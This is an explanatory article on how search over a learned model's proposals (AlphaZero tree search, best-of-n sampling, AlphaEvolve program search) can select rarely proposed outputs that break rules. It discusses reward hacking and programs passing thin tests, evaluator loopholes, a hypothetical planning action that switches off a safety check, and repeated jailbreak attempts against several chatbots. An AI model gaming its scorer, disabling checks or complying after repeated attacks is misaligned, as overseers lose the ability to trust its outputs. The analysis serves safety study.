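# Learned proposal networks combined with search, from AlphaZero to best-of-n sampling

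## The proposer, the search and the scorer

Many AI systems produce an answer in two stages. A trained model suggests possibilities, and a separate procedure rates them and keeps the best. Chess and Go programs of the AlphaGo line work this way, as do language models that write a hundred answers to a question and return one. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve also does this, rewriting programs over many rounds and keeping the versions with the highest scores. The final output is usually better than the model's first guess would be. It can also be something the model would hardly ever produce in a single attempt, which is a safety concern when some of the rare suggestions break rules.

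### One chess move and one coding task

The *proposer*, which research papers usually call the policy, is the learned model that assigns probabilities to possible outputs and generates them. Each output is a *candidate*, such as a move, an answer, a program or a sequence of actions. A *scorer* is anything that rates candidates. The *search* is the procedure that determines how many candidates to generate, which to examine more closely and which to keep.

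The proposer is a neural network that takes in a chess position and gives every legal move a probability. Among thirty or so moves, an obvious recapture might get 40% and a queen sacrifice 0.1%. A move's probability before any search is its *prior*. The scorer is a second output of the network that estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search follows promising moves several turns ahead and scores the positions it reaches. It may then select the queen sacrifice despite its low prior.

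A user might ask a language model for a function that sorts dates without using outside libraries. The model is the proposer, and each complete program it writes is a candidate. The scorer is a test suite that runs each program and counts the correct outputs. The search can be as simple as having the model write fifty programs and keeping the one that passes the most tests. If the tests check only the output, a program that imports an outside library can score as high as one that follows the instruction.

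A *verifier* checks whether a candidate is correct or permitted, often returning only pass or fail. A *reward model* is trained to return a number for how good an answer looks. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) uses both and treats the reward model as a stand-in for the verifier, which defines correctness. The function h(r) = Pr(V = 1 | R = r) relates the two by giving the probability that a candidate with reward score r passes the verifier. Taking the top-scoring candidate is a good policy if h keeps rising with r. If h falls at the top of the range, the highest-scoring candidates are less likely to pass than those just below them. Some papers also use "verifier" for a trained model that only estimates the probability of correctness.

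### Three families of search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each simulation moves down from the root, at each step favouring moves with a high average score, a high prior and few visits. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network supplies priors for the moves there and a value for the position, and the program uses that value to update the average score of every move along the path. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, ran 800 simulations per search while training AlphaZero. In match play the program then chose the most visited move, so scores affected the choice indirectly, through their effect on visit counts.

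Best-of-n is a simpler method that draws n answers to the same prompt, scores each one and returns the answer with the highest score. A 2025 survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, calls it the most common way to select among samples with a reward model. The draws are independent, so a server with enough capacity can generate them all at once. Some newer versions adjust the number of draws as they go. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) proposes drawing a first batch, then using its best score and the time it took to decide whether to draw a second. Even then, the scores affect only how many more answers the model writes, and those answers come from the same distribution as the first batch.

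In program search, the scores affect what the proposer sees next. The search starts from a few simple programs. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, an evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the high scorers become the material for the next round. Most of the later population can therefore inherit a trick that turned up by luck in an early round. The system can also examine far more candidates than it makes calls to the language model. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for a mathematical object within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. One such program may try millions of constructions, and its score is that of the best one it finds.

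| Family | What it proposes | What scores it | Do later candidates depend on earlier scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Moves, followed several turns ahead | A value network, or the rules once a line of play ends the game | Yes: simulations concentrate on moves that have scored well |
| Best-of-n | Complete answers | A reward model, verifier or test suite | No: every draw comes from the same distribution |
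| Program search | Rewritten programs | An evaluator that runs each program | Yes: high scorers go into later prompts |

### From AlphaGo to AlphaEvolve

Game programs had combined search with scoring for decades before 2016. AlphaGo's contribution was to learn both the proposals and the scores with deep neural networks. A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 turns, which makes far too many sequences to enumerate. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how two networks reduced the search. A policy network, which learned from 30 million positions in games on an online Go server, narrowed the moves to consider. A value network predicted the winner, so the search could stop well before the end of a game. AlphaGo blended that prediction with the result of a quick playout to the finish.

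In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without human games. AlphaZero, introduced late the same year, extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In AlphaZero, a single network supplies both the move probabilities and the value. Training shifts the probabilities towards the moves the search selects most, so a move that the search kept selecting received a higher prior in later games. In a system of this kind, how rarely the proposer suggests a move can therefore change during training. The learned priors also made the search very selective. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, report that it searched about 60 thousand chess positions a second, compared with roughly 60 million for the conventional engine Stockfish.

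Language model systems divided the work in the same way. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sampled 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and returned the one that a second trained model ranked highest. The second model was trained on solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right, so some solutions with flawed reasoning were labelled correct. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) sampled up to millions of programs per contest problem. AlphaCode discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted at most ten.

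FunSearch followed in 2023, using language models to search for programs by evolving a single short function. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a successor that works on entire codebases. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the agent as a core component of the company's infrastructure. A July 2026 update to the post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) records the agent's general release to Google Cloud customers.

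Designers of these systems have repeatedly tried to keep the proposer varied, which directly affects rare proposals. AlphaGo's team had a stronger policy network, improved through self-play, but the network that imitated humans worked better inside the search. The team guessed that this was because people choose a diverse set of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrated on a single best one. AlphaZero's training added random noise to the priors at the root. Cobbe and colleagues stopped training their generator after two passes through the data because more training would have made its solutions too similar. They also sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words come up more often. AlphaCode also used a relatively high temperature and attached random topic tags to its prompts. Georgiev and colleagues found that an occasional suggestion from a cheaper, weaker model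 could help a run, perhaps because it added variety. Each of these choices can raise the share of unusual candidates, so how often a model breaks a rule in ordinary use may be a poor guide to how often it proposes breaking one inside a search.

### Where a restriction can sit

A *restriction* is a rule that the designers want every output to obey, whether or not the scorer checks it. It can be built into the generator, applied as a hard filter, included in the score as a penalty, or missing from the system.

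Chess is the clearest example of a restriction built into the generator. AlphaZero's network has an output for each of 4,672 conceivable moves (64 starting squares times 73 kinds of move), most of them illegal in any given position. The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest, so the search never considers an illegal move, however long it runs and however highly the move might have scored. This works because the rules of chess are exact and a program can apply them to each move before considering it. Few of the rules that people care about outside games can be applied this way. For example, a ban on misleading the user can't be turned into a list of forbidden next words.

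A hard filter lets the proposer generate anything and then discards every candidate that fails a check, however high its score. AlphaCode's example tests remove about 99% of its samples. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a version of AlphaEvolve in which only top-ranking programs that are also correct return to the database. But a candidate that breaks the restriction without failing the check receives no penalty, so enforcement depends entirely on how well the check detects violations.

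Detection can be poor. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* reports an audit of 50 problems that one of its models had apparently solved, with a million samples per problem. The auditors read one accepted program for each problem. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 62% were wrong. Adding many more tests and removing the problems that had too few lowered this figure to 4%, but 46% were still either wrong or too slow, and a contest's time and memory limits are restrictions in the sense used here. The paper also notes that drawing fewer samples tends to lower the rate of false passes.

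A penalty lowers the score of any candidate that breaks the restriction. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of a search for a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them, that has 50 points and as many lines as possible but no closed loops of three or four lines. A standard score is E − λC, where E is the number of lines, C is the number of forbidden loops and λ is the penalty for each one. If the best graph without forbidden loops has E₀ lines, a graph with forbidden loops scores higher whenever E − E₀ > λC. At λ = 1, for example, a graph with three extra lines and two forbidden loops would do so.

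The remedy here is easy. Since 50 points allow at most 1,225 lines, any λ above that makes the penalty for a violation larger than anything the violation could gain. The designer can even set the score of an illegal candidate to minus infinity, which turns the penalty into a filter. However, Georgiev and colleagues found that in some problems a smoothly varying score led to better results, and faster, than an abrupt one. A flat minus infinity does not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, so it can't guide the search from illegal candidates toward legal ones. A reward model trained on human preferences has no λ to raise, and the weight it gives a restriction is whatever its training produced.

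A penalty has the filter's weakness as well as its own, because it also needs a check that recognises the violation. In some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, a condition such as positivity had to hold everywhere, but the evaluator tested only a discrete approximation of it. Georgiev and colleagues list this among the loopholes that let the system score well without a genuine solution.

Finally, the restriction may be missing from both the search and the scorer, as in the date-sorting task if its tests ignore imports. The user's instruction may still make the proposer less likely to use a forbidden library, but nothing after that step discourages it. If breaking the rule doesn't affect the score, selecting by score leaves programs that break it about as common as they were. If forbidden libraries make programs more reliable, selection favours them.

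### What selection does to rarity

A *restriction-defeating proposal* is a candidate that scores well by breaking a restriction or evading its check. The *base rate* is the probability that one unselected sample is such a proposal. Restriction-defeating proposals overlap with *reward hacking*, the wider term for scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure. But a wrong program can pass thin tests without breaking any rule that protects people. That is an error in scoring, and a *held-out test*, one that the search never uses, can expose it. Much of the research on selection concerns such errors, and its evidence applies to broken safety rules only where the base rates and the scores behave alike.

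Suppose a proposer produces a particular kind of proposal once in ten thousand samples. A pool of ten thousand independent samples will more likely than not contain at least one. Best-of-n then selects the candidate with the highest score, however improbable it was. Tree search also uses the prior when it allocates visits, so an unlikely move starts at a disadvantage that good evaluations must overcome. In program search, an unlikely idea needs to succeed only once before the system begins to copy it.

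Cobbe and colleagues warned in 2021 of the risk that search finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". The effect is measured by *amplification*, which is how many times more likely an outcome is after selection than in a single sample. For example, if a proposer rarely suggests breaking a restriction, amplification measures how selection among many candidates changes the probability of that outcome.

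## Theory of tree search: how a rarely proposed move gets chosen

Best-of-n can rate an improbable answer only if it samples that answer. A tree search in chess starts with every legal move as a candidate, however low its prior, and uses a selection rule to determine when to examine each one. The theory is therefore mostly about how long the search takes to examine a low-prior move, and what happens afterward.

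### The four steps of a simulation

For every move in every position in its tree, AlphaZero stores three numbers. P is the move's prior, n counts the simulations that have taken the move, and Q is the average value that those simulations brought back. A simulation begins with *selection*. Starting from the current position, the root of the tree, it takes the move with the highest score on this formula:

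Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

N is the sum of n over all the moves in that position, and c is a constant that sets the weight of the second term, an exploration bonus. The simulation applies this rule, called PUCT, at each position it reaches. A move's bonus grows while the search visits other moves and shrinks when the search visits that one. Because the bonus is proportional to P, it grows very slowly for a move with a tiny prior.

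Eventually the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. In the *expansion* step, the program adds the position, with n = 0 for each of its legal moves. In the *evaluation* step, the network supplies the priors and a value, or the rules supply the value if the game is over. The *backup* step carries that value up the path to the root, adds one to every n along the path, and updates every Q to include the value. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) gives pseudocode for these steps, including a change of sign for the opponent's moves. This sign change makes the search look for the opponent's best replies too, so a move keeps a high Q only if it is still good against those replies.

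The program chooses its final move using only the visit counts, n. In matches it plays the most visited move, but during training Silver and colleagues had it pick a move at random with probability proportional to its visit count. A high count is harder to get by accident than a high average, because one lucky evaluation can produce a high average, but a move must keep scoring well to get a high count.

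PUCT is now the standard rule, but its designers seem to have found it by trial and error. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, notes that nobody has published a complete proof linking it to the older rules it resembles. The bonus in those rules grows with the logarithm of N, far more slowly than PUCT's, which grows with the square root of N.

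### A move with a prior of one in ten thousand

Suppose c = 1.5 and the main move in a position has a prior of 0.6 and a value of 0.50. A rare move has a prior of 0.0001, roughly the probability that AlphaGo's developers quoted for its move 37 against Lee Sedol. All the other moves are clearly worse. Until the search tries the rare move, almost every visit goes to the main one, so n is close to N and the main move's score is about 0.50 + 0.9/√N. The rare move's score is its starting value plus 0.00015√N. As N grows, the main move's score falls and the rare move's rises, and the search tries the rare move once its score is higher.

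An untried move has no average yet, so the designer has to pick a starting value for it. If the designer uses the parent position's value, about 0.50 here, it cancels against the main move's value, and the scores cross when 0.00015√N = 0.9/√N, or N = 6,000. This is the ratio of the two priors and doesn't depend on the constant c. If untried moves start 0.05 lower, the scores cross when 0.00015√N = 0.05 + 0.9/√N, so the first try comes after about 123,000 visits. In Frankston and Howard's pseudocode, untried moves start at zero, which is 0.50 lower in this position and delays the first try to about 11 million visits.

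| Starting value of an untried move | First visit to the rare move | Rare move becomes the most visited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (the parent's value) | about 6,000 | about 12,000 |
| 0.45 | about 123,000 | about 246,000 |
| 0 | about 11 million | about 22 million |

The last column assumes that the rare move scores 0.9 when the search finally tries it, and that later visits agree. In the first row, the main move's score at that moment is about 0.51 and the rare move's is about 0.90, so the next two simulations take the rare move. The main move's bonus slowly recovers, since its n stays near 6,000 while N grows, but it doesn't reach the 0.40 needed for another visit until N is about 7 million. A few visits may go to other moves, but nearly all the rest go to the rare move, which needs some 6,000 to match the main move's count. A search that stopped at 9,000 would still play the main move, even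 though the rare one had averaged 0.9 over about 3,000 visits.

If the 0.9 was a fluke and every later visit to the rare move returned 0.3, the move's average would fall to 0.50 after three visits in total, and the search would go back to the main move.

If the prior is ten times lower, the first try comes ten times later under the first convention, at 60,000 visits, and about ninety times later under the second, at about 11 million. The increase is larger under the second because, with a handicap, the wait grows with nearly the square of the rarity. In a similar position, with untried moves starting at the parent's value, a move would need a prior of about 0.00075 to get a single visit in one of AlphaZero's 800-simulation training searches, and roughly twice that to end up with the most visits. In match play, a minute of search at 60 to 80 thousand positions a second gives around four million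 visits, enough for the first two rows of the table but not the third.

How soon the search tries a rarely proposed move also depends on the values of the moves it has already tried. If the main move were worth −0.50 and untried moves started at zero, every untried move would look better than the main one. The search would then try all thirty or so legal moves within its first hundred visits, almost regardless of their priors.

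### Visit counts as a compromise with the prior

The example follows from a more general result. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the visit counts approximate the solution to an optimisation problem that the designers of PUCT had never written down. If y(a) is the share of visits that goes to move a, the counts approach the shares that maximise

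Σ y(a)Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The first part is the average value. The second is a penalty for departing from the prior, where KL(P, y) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/y(a)) is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the visits match the prior. The penalty's weight is λ = c√N/(A + N), where A is the number of legal moves. This weight shrinks roughly as 1/√N. With thirty legal moves and c = 1.5, λ is about 0.115 after 100 visits, 0.019 after 6,000 and 0.0015 after a million. As the search runs longer, its choice therefore depends more on the values and less on the prior.

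In a short derivation, Frankston and Howard differentiate the objective with respect to y(a). The result is the PUCT score of move a, apart from the 1 in PUCT's denominator and a constant common to every move. At the optimum all the scores must be equal, since otherwise shifting visits towards the move with the highest score would improve the objective. PUCT makes this shift one visit at a time. Solving for the shares gives y(a) = λP(a)/(α − Q(a)), where α is the common score. No share is zero, so the search never entirely stops visiting a bad move. In Frankston and Howard's illustration with two slot machines, the worse machine's share of the plays falls only as 1/√N.

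The direction of the penalty matters a great deal for rare moves. KL(P, y) becomes large when a move with a high prior loses nearly all its visits, but nothing in it specifically penalizes giving a large share to a move with a low prior. Suppose that after 100 visits the rare move was already known to be worth 0.9, with the main move at 0.50 and the others at 0.30. The formula would give the rare move about 75% of the visits. If the penalty were KL(y, P), the reverse form that many reinforcement learning methods use, the solution would be proportional to P·exp(Q/λ), and the rare move would get about 0.5%. The penalty implicit in AlphaZero's search therefore holds back a known good move very weakly. The rare move in the example is delayed because its value is unknown until the search tries it, and because the visit counts then need time to catch up.

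Grill and colleagues point out that after a search discovers a promising new line, many more simulations may pass before the visit counts reflect it, and that some moves need a large budget to get even one visit. If the target shares stay fixed, the actual shares after N visits to A moves come within (A − 1)/(A + N) of them, which is under half a percentage point for thirty moves and 6,000 visits. But finding a good rare move changes the target abruptly. In the example, the exact solution at 6,000 visits would jump to about 96% for the rare move, which had received only one of those visits.

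Grill and colleagues therefore proposed computing the exact solution and using it to search, act and train. They tested this on MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. On the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has at most 18 actions, their version did much better than the original with 5 simulations per move, and the two performed similarly with about 24 or more. A program that acted on the exact solution would also avoid the second half of the delay in the table, because it could start playing the rare move as soon as it had a value for it, without waiting for its count to overtake those of the other moves.

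### How long the delay can last

Tree search will eventually choose a rarely proposed move if the move's prior is above zero and its estimated value shows its merit. A low prior delays this but doesn't limit how much search can raise the move's probability, whereas best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most n. Networks usually give every legal move a probability above zero, so in practice only a mask, such as the one AlphaZero applies to illegal moves, rules a move out permanently.

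How long a rarely proposed move waits for its first visit depends heavily on the square root in PUCT. Grill and colleagues also describe a rule with the more standard bonus, c·√(P·log N/(1 + n)). If untried moves start at zero, the rare move in the example would get its first visit under that rule after more than 10⁴⁸⁰ simulations, compared with 11 million under PUCT. The bonus in that rule also grows without limit, but here it would grow too slowly to make a practical difference.

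The example also assumed that the first visit reveals a move's value. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) studied what happens when it doesn't. Under UCT, an older rule without learned priors, the search visits every position infinitely often in the limit, but it can take extremely long to settle. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) extended the result to AlphaZero's rule. In its test case, a player faces a series of D choices between stopping and going on. Stopping at once gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, each later stop gives less, and only going on D times in a row gives the full reward of 1. Exploring only part of the long path therefore makes it look worse than stopping at once. With D = 20, c = 4 and priors of one half for both options, the search needs more than 10²⁰⁰ simulations to reach the best reward, while trying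 every sequence of twenty two-way choices would take about a million. The proof assumes that the search keeps returning to lines it has already finished, so the bound wouldn't apply to a program that avoided this.

Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, tested the conventional engine Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, on a corrected version of Plaskett's Puzzle, an endgame problem with a forced mate in 15 moves. Leela's network gave the winning first move a prior of 7.4%, which is not rare, and another move 15.8%. After 60 million positions, 92.5% of the search had gone to the other move and 7.4% to the winning one, and Leela had not found the mate. The solution involves a sacrifice that looks bad until the whole line has been searched, so the average value did not steer the search deeper. When the researchers played the first move for it,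 Leela found the rest after 5.5 million positions. Stockfish solved the puzzle unaided.

Tree search can therefore miss a proposal that breaks a restriction if it pays off only after many steps that look unpromising on their own. This obstacle doesn't apply to a shortcut that raises the score immediately, and the worked example better illustrates that case.

The list of moves may also be incomplete, because continuous controls and actions made of many parts give too many options to enumerate. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) handles such cases by planning over a sampled subset of actions. An action outside the sample gets no visits however long the search runs, so a rare move has to be drawn first, much as in best-of-n.

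### Root noise and searches with few visits

During training, AlphaZero adds noise to the root priors, which gives moves the network doesn't favour a better chance of being visited. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) gives the new prior as (1 − ε)p + εd, where p is the network's prior for a move and d is the move's share of a random draw that sums to 1 across all moves. The draw comes from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter Silver and colleagues set at 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go. Values this low put most of each draw on a few moves, which vary from draw to draw.

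Noise can greatly raise the prior of a very rare move. With thirty legal moves and ε = 0.25, an average share of the noise would lift the prior in the example from 0.0001 to about 0.0084. If untried moves start at the parent's value, the search then first tries the move after about a hundred visits, well within the 800 of a training search. If the move scores well, training can raise its prior for later games.

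*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) argues that this kind of noise doesn't guarantee that search improves on the network, and can make play worse when the network was already right. It also shows how a search with few visits can fail without any noise. Suppose that three moves have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 0, 0 and 1. Sampling a move from the network's priors scores 0.2 on average, because it picks the third move one time in five. A search that spends its two visits on the two most probable moves never tries the third, and scores 0.

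Their remedy is to choose the moves to examine by random sampling. The program adds a random number to the logarithm of each prior and keeps the moves with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing moves without replacement, with chances set by the priors. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which gives the method its name. The program then visits the chosen moves, adds a rescaled value to each total and plays the move with the highest result. Before the values are added, the move with the highest total is the one that sampling from the network would have produced. If the values are correct, adding them can only switch the choice to a move at least as good, so the average result is guaranteed to be no worse than the network's own. In the three-move example, two draws would include the good move about 49% of the time.

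When more visits are available, the method uses Sequential Halving. A search of 200 simulations might start with 16 sampled moves, divide the simulations into four equal rounds and drop the worse half of the remaining moves after each round. Danihelka and colleagues argue that PUCT has the wrong objective at the root, because it comes from a theory in which every poor choice made along the way is penalized. At the root only the final recommendation matters, so trying a bad move there does no harm beyond using up a visit. *Twice Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (2025) adopts both this view and Sequential Halving.

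On a 9×9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. With 400 simulations, on full-size Go and chess, the Gumbel versions matched or exceeded the old ones. The change also gives a move with a tiny prior some chance of a visit even in a very short search. But if the move misses the initial draw, that search never visits it at the root, however many simulations it runs, whereas the old search would eventually have reached it.

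### What the values have to get right

These arguments all depend on Q being a fair estimate of a move's value. Trudeau and Bowling state that search improves the policy as long as the values it uses are accurate enough. Silver and colleagues give a reason to expect that search can tolerate some error, which is that AlphaZero averages over many positions below a move, so separate errors tend to cancel. The search in a conventional chess engine instead takes the best line for each side and can carry the single largest error to the top of the tree. The three-visit fluke in the worked example is a small case of errors cancelling through averaging.

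Averaging does not reduce an error that all the positions below a move share. If the network overrates a whole type of position by 0.4, every visit repeats the error, and the visit counts build up as they would for a real advantage. The problem is probably worse for rare moves, because the network has trained on fewer of the positions that follow them. Trudeau and Bowling point out that AlphaZero always starts its training games from the opening position and varies moves at random only near the start, which leaves much of the game tree unexplored. When they started training games from an archive of other positions, the program learned faster in Connect Four and 9×9 Go. They attribute part of the gain to a value network that generalised better.

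A missing restriction is a separate problem, which accurate values don't solve. Suppose that the moves are actions in a planning system, and that the rare one finishes the task by switching off a check that the designers wanted left on. If the value measures only whether the task gets done, 0.9 may be correct. The restriction can enter PUCT only through P or Q. Training may have pushed P down to 0.0001, but as the table shows, this keeps the action from being chosen only while the search is short. Doubling the search budget, or changing the starting value of untried moves by 0.05, can determine whether the system takes the forbidden action.

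A small penalty on the rare move's value may not change which move the search chooses. A penalty of 0.3 lowers that value to 0.6, which is still above the main move's 0.50, and the rare move becomes the most visited at about 12,000 visits, as it did without the penalty. Only a penalty above 0.4 keeps the main move ahead.

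## Theory of best-of-n: how often a rare proposal is returned

Best-of-n returns a rare proposal only if it appears among the n draws and gets the top score. This makes the mathematics much simpler than for tree search. It also means that the probability of returning the proposal in one round of selection cannot exceed the probability of drawing it at least once.

### The chance that n draws contain it

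Let p be the base rate of a restriction-defeating proposal, such as a date-sorting program that imports a forbidden library and passes every test. One draw misses it with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so all n miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one hits it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1/10,000, the chance of drawing the proposal at least once is 0.01% with one draw, about 1% with 100 draws and 63% with 10,000. As long as n·p is small, the chance is almost exactly n·p. It then levels off, because a second copy of the proposal in the same pool adds nothing. Pools of 10,000 contain one copy on average, but 37% of them contain none. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 30,000 draws.

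The product n·p is also an upper bound on the chance of returning a rule-breaking program under any selection rule. A selection rule can return such a program only if the pool contains one, and the chance of that can't exceed the sum of the n separate chances. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, rely on the general form of this fact. Even a selection rule that is random and depends on the samples in any way can't make an outcome more than n times as likely as it was in a single sample, so amplification in best-of-n is at most n. This bound does not carry over to program search, where p can change from round to round.

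Using the ceiling requires an estimate of p, and small values of p are hard to measure. If 1,000 test samples contain no rule-breaking answer, the base rate could still be 0.3%, because at that rate 1,000 samples will contain none about 5% of the time. A new pool of 1,000 samples would then contain at least one rule-breaking answer 95% of the time. Finding no rule-breaking answers in a test of single samples is therefore weak evidence that a search drawing the same number of samples will not encounter one.

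### What the scorer does with it

If the scorer rates the rare proposal above every permitted answer, best-of-n returns it whenever the pool contains it, and the full rise applies.

A scorer can also give rule-breaking answers the same distribution of scores as other answers. The returned answer then breaks the rule with probability p for any n, because increasing n raises the expected numbers of rule-breaking and other answers in the same proportion.

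The scorer may instead penalise the proposal heavily but miss a fraction m of cases. If the missed cases outscore the permitted answers, they act like a rarer proposal with base rate mp, so the chance of returning one is 1 − (1 − mp)ⁿ. The table uses p = 1/10,000 throughout.

| How the scorer treats the proposal | 1 draw | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers it to everything else | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
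| Is indifferent to it | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Penalises it but misses one case in ten | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Prefers it to all but a better honest answer, ten times as common | 0.01% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 0.003% |

In the third row, the penalty has no effect on a single draw because there is no alternative to return. It helps with more draws, but the returned rate climbs back above p once n exceeds roughly 1/m. A check that catches 99% of violations therefore keeps the rate from exceeding p only up to about 100 draws. For a search of 10,000 draws, the check could miss no more than about one violation in 10,000.

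The last row uses a formula from *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Best-of-n returns a given answer with probability exactly Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the share of samples that score no higher than that answer and G is the share that score strictly lower. In this row, an honest answer with a base rate of 1/1,000 scores higher than the rule-breaking one, so F = 0.999 and G = 0.9989. The chance of returning the rule-breaking answer peaks at 3.5% after about 950 draws and then falls, because larger pools nearly always contain the better honest answer. More search can therefore make a rule-breaking answer more or less likely to be returned, depending on whether the proposer can produce an honest answer that scores higher.

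The formula depends only on the order of the scores, so best-of-n returns an answer that wins narrowly as reliably as one that wins by a wide margin. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives an equivalent formula and conjectures that this dependence on rank makes best-of-n more robust to reward hacking, since an answer gains nothing from scoring higher than it needs to rank first. That seems right when a few answers get wildly inflated scores and a method that weighs scores by their size would favor them. It gives no protection against a rule-breaking answer that already ranks first. As in the tree-search example, a penalty that leaves that answer on top does not change how often it is returned.

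As n grows, best-of-n's win rate over a single sample, judged by the scorer's own ratings, levels off much sooner than the chance of returning a rare proposal. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n beats a single sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 raises that limit only from 99.0% to 99.99%, but it raises the chance of returning the preferred rare proposal from 1% to 63%. The extra draws help very little on an ordinary request, where most answers are acceptable, but they may be the only way to get a correct answer to a hard problem.

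### Why hard tasks are worse

A pass-or-fail verifier can leave several candidates tied at the top. Suppose that the system picks one of the passing answers at random. Let s be the probability that a single sample passes honestly, and let p be the probability that it passes by breaking the rule. The rule-breaking share of passing answers is then

p / (p + s)

Suppose a sample passes by breaking the rule with probability p = 1/10,000. On an easy task where s = 30% of samples are honest solutions, about 0.03% of passing answers break the rule, or one in 3,000. On a hard task where s = 0.01%, 50% of passing answers do. If the task has no honest solution, every passing answer breaks the rule.

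On the easy task, ten draws nearly always include an honest pass, so further draws leave the chance of returning a rule-breaking answer near 0.03%. On the hard task, that chance rises from about 1% after 100 draws to 43% after 10,000, because the search continues until it finds an answer that passes, either honestly or by breaking the rules.

Beirami and colleagues analyse a related procedure, *rewind-and-repeat*, which draws answers one at a time and stops at the first whose score reaches a threshold. It multiplies the probability of every passing answer by one over the pass rate and reduces the rest to zero. In the example, this multiplier, which is also the average number of draws needed, is about 3.3 for the easy task and 5,000 for the hard one. Within one task, the number of draws doesn't affect the odds that the passing answer is honest. Across tasks with similar p, however, needing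 many draws is a sign that s is small, so a success that took thousands of draws deserves closer scrutiny than one that took three.

This comparison holds p fixed. The gap between the two tasks would be wider if the proposer used forbidden shortcuts more often on problems it can't solve within the rules. The comparison also assumes that the system chooses at random among the proposals that pass. If it instead chooses the fastest, and forbidden shortcuts run faster, the chance of returning a shortcut rises with n on the easy task too.

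### What repeated sampling has shown

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how often large pools of samples contain a correct answer. It defines *coverage* as the fraction of problems that at least one sample solves, and *precision* as how often a selection method can pick out the correct samples. Coverage is the measured counterpart of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where the rare proposal is a correct solution.

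Their largest increases came from weak models. The table compares their results with what the formula would give if every problem in a set were equally hard.

| Model and problem set | Solved with one sample | Samples per problem | Solved by at least one | Formula with equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, contest programming | 0.02% | 10,000 | 7.1% | 86% |
| Pythia-160M, competition mathematics | 0.27% | 10,000 | 57% | over 99.9% |
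| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, software repairs | 15.9% | 250 | 56% | over 99.9% |

Repeated sampling does find many rare correct answers, but far more slowly than the average success rate would suggest. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why. On each problem, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula implies, and they confirmed this on 128 mathematics problems. But p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varies enormously between problems. The easy ones are solved within a few attempts, and after that progress depends on problems whose p is very small.

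Across a set of problems, the negative logarithm of the average success rate after k attempts often follows a power law, a·k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this happens exactly when the density of problems with single-attempt success rate p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. When b is smaller, more problems have single-attempt success rates near zero, and extra attempts help more slowly.

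Schaeffer and colleagues applied the same analysis to repeated attempts to get Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B to comply with 159 harmful requests. An attacker who keeps trying until something works corresponds to a scorer that always prefers the violation. As before, the chance that every attempt at a given request failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. For Llama 3 8B, the average success rate rose faster than any power law because every request succeeded within the sampling budget, so there were no very resistant requests to slow the average. These results support the formula for violations, but they come from deliberate attacks and don't measure how often a model breaks a rule when nobody is trying to make it do so.

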